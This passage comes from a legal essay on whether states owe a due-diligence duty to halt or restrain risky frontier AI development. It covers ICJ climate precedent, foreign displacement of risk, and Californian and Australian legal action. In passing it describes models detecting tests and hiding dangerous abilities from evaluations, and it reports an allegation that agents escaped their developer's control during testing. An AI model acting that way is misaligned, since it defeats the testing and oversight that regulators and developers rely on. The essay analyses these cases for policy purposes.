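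A *conditional halt* stops a particular activity until the company meets a stated requirement. After the Medicare breach, for instance, a regulator might have kept agents that lacked safeguards off the internet until OpenAI showed it could detect unauthorised access within an hour. A *prohibition* has no such condition, so new evidence can end it only if the government changes the law in response.

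Because the duty is one of conduct, two states could choose different restraints and both comply. One might license each large training run, and the other might empower inspectors to stop runs. A court would ask whether the chosen system was reasonably capable of controlling the risk and whether officials enforced it, without having to decide which system was best.

To show that a halt was the only diligent measure, a claimant would need reliable evidence of a very grave risk and good reason to think that milder measures would fail or come too late. The claimant would also have to show that the government could enforce the halt, and that it would reduce the risk with a burden proportionate to the danger. The Medicare breach does not meet these conditions, because better isolation and monitoring would have dealt with most of the danger.

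The hypothetical run could meet them if testing turned out to be useless. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and if the system could hide its dangerous abilities from every available test, the option in the second row of the table would be unavailable. The government would then have to choose between accepting the full 1% risk and stopping the run, and a halt might well be the only measure consistent with due diligence.

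A permanent ban also requires that no evidence the company could realistically produce would make the activity acceptable. This is very difficult to show for a technology that is changing so quickly. A state could nearly always choose a strict conditional halt instead, which has the same effect as a ban as long as nobody can meet the condition.

### If development moves elsewhere

Governments often object that restraint by one state is pointless because another state's companies will build the same system. Swenson reports that President Trump favours rapid development partly to keep the United States ahead of China.

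The ICJ addressed a related problem in the climate case, since no state can solve climate change alone. It held that states must take individual measures in co-operation with others and make good-faith efforts to arrive at "appropriate forms of collective action", but need not conclude treaties (304). They have some discretion over how they regulate, but may not use it as an excuse to refuse to co-operate or to treat their efforts as purely voluntary (306).

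Under the duty to co-operate, a state that hosts AI developers could not cite foreign competition as a reason for doing nothing at home while refusing to discuss common rules. It would have to propose talks or respond seriously to other states' proposals, share information about incidents, and consider joint standards. In September 2026, Australia and 21 other countries called for global oversight of AI, according to Coker, so a willing host state would have had partners. If it negotiated honestly, it would have satisfied the duty even if its main rival refused every proposal and no agreement resulted.

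The customary duty to co-operate concerns the environment, and the Court treated the Paris Agreement as an example of the co-operation required. There is no comparable agreement or shared numerical goal for AI. A claimant would therefore have to establish that the duty extends to AI, and would have less to judge a government's efforts by.

The objection about displacement is also stronger for AI than for emissions in one respect. If one country burns less coal, less carbon dioxide enters the atmosphere, even if other countries offset part of the cut by burning more. If a country stops a dangerous training run and a less careful company abroad completes it, the whole danger may return. Suppose halting the hypothetical run created a 30% chance that a foreign company would carry out the same run without safeguards, at a 1% risk of disaster. That would add 0.3 percentage points to the 0.1% risk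 that remains after a halt, for a total of about 0.4%, the same as if the host state had allowed the run with independent testing.

A court could consider this when deciding whether a halt was an appropriate measure, but it would need evidence that a foreign company was able and likely to do the same. The objection is also weak against the milder restraints. Few companies would leave the United States because they had to report intrusions within three days, and a reporting rule makes Australia safer whatever China does.

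### Routes to a court

Australia could sue the United States at the ICJ over the Medicare breach only if both states consented to the Court's jurisdiction. The United States ended its general acceptance of that jurisdiction in 1986, and China does not generally accept it either. Unless a treaty gave the Court jurisdiction over the dispute, Australia would need the United States to agree to that particular case.

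The UN General Assembly could avoid this obstacle by requesting an advisory opinion, as it did on climate change. A request needs only a majority of the members voting, but states that supported the UN's scientific panel on AI might not support a legal ruling. The Court could then decide whether the duty of prevention covers AI and what precaution means when experts disagree. This would be risky for supporters of regulation, because the judges might answer that the duty is confined to the environment. The process would also be slow. The climate opinion came almost 28 months after the request, and an assessment of AI can be out of date within a year.

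The most direct current attempt to stop frontier AI development is a lawsuit in California. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, citing documented cyberattacks and executives' own warnings that the technology could destroy humanity.

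The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint names five practices as unlawful, including the development of superintelligence and the use of AI systems to improve themselves. No court had ruled on these claims when the groups filed them. The climate opinions would give the groups little direct help, because the duty of prevention binds only states. The groups must instead persuade a judge that California law already forbids conduct that neither Congress nor the California legislature has expressly banned.

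Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought a narrower case against OpenAI alone, over how it tests its models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the same statute and on public nuisance law. It alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages.

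Bonta's suit is closer to what due diligence requires, because a public authority is investigating a specific danger and asking a court to correct it. If it succeeds, the United States could cite it as evidence that American law is effectively enforced. But the complaint calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". A foreign government could quote those words against the United States, since international law treats California's officials as organs of the American state.

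Australia is strengthening its own law. The Albanese government accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review, including recommendations to consider mandatory reporting and options for a "failure to prevent" offence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Such offences usually make a company liable for harm done on its behalf unless it had adequate procedures to prevent it, which is much like holding the company itself to a due diligence standard. The government also plans a dedicated regulator that can impose significant penalties (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)). Penalties are hard to enforce against a company with no staff or assets in the country. PM&C therefore recommends encouraging frontier companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, partly to give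 the government more leverage over them.
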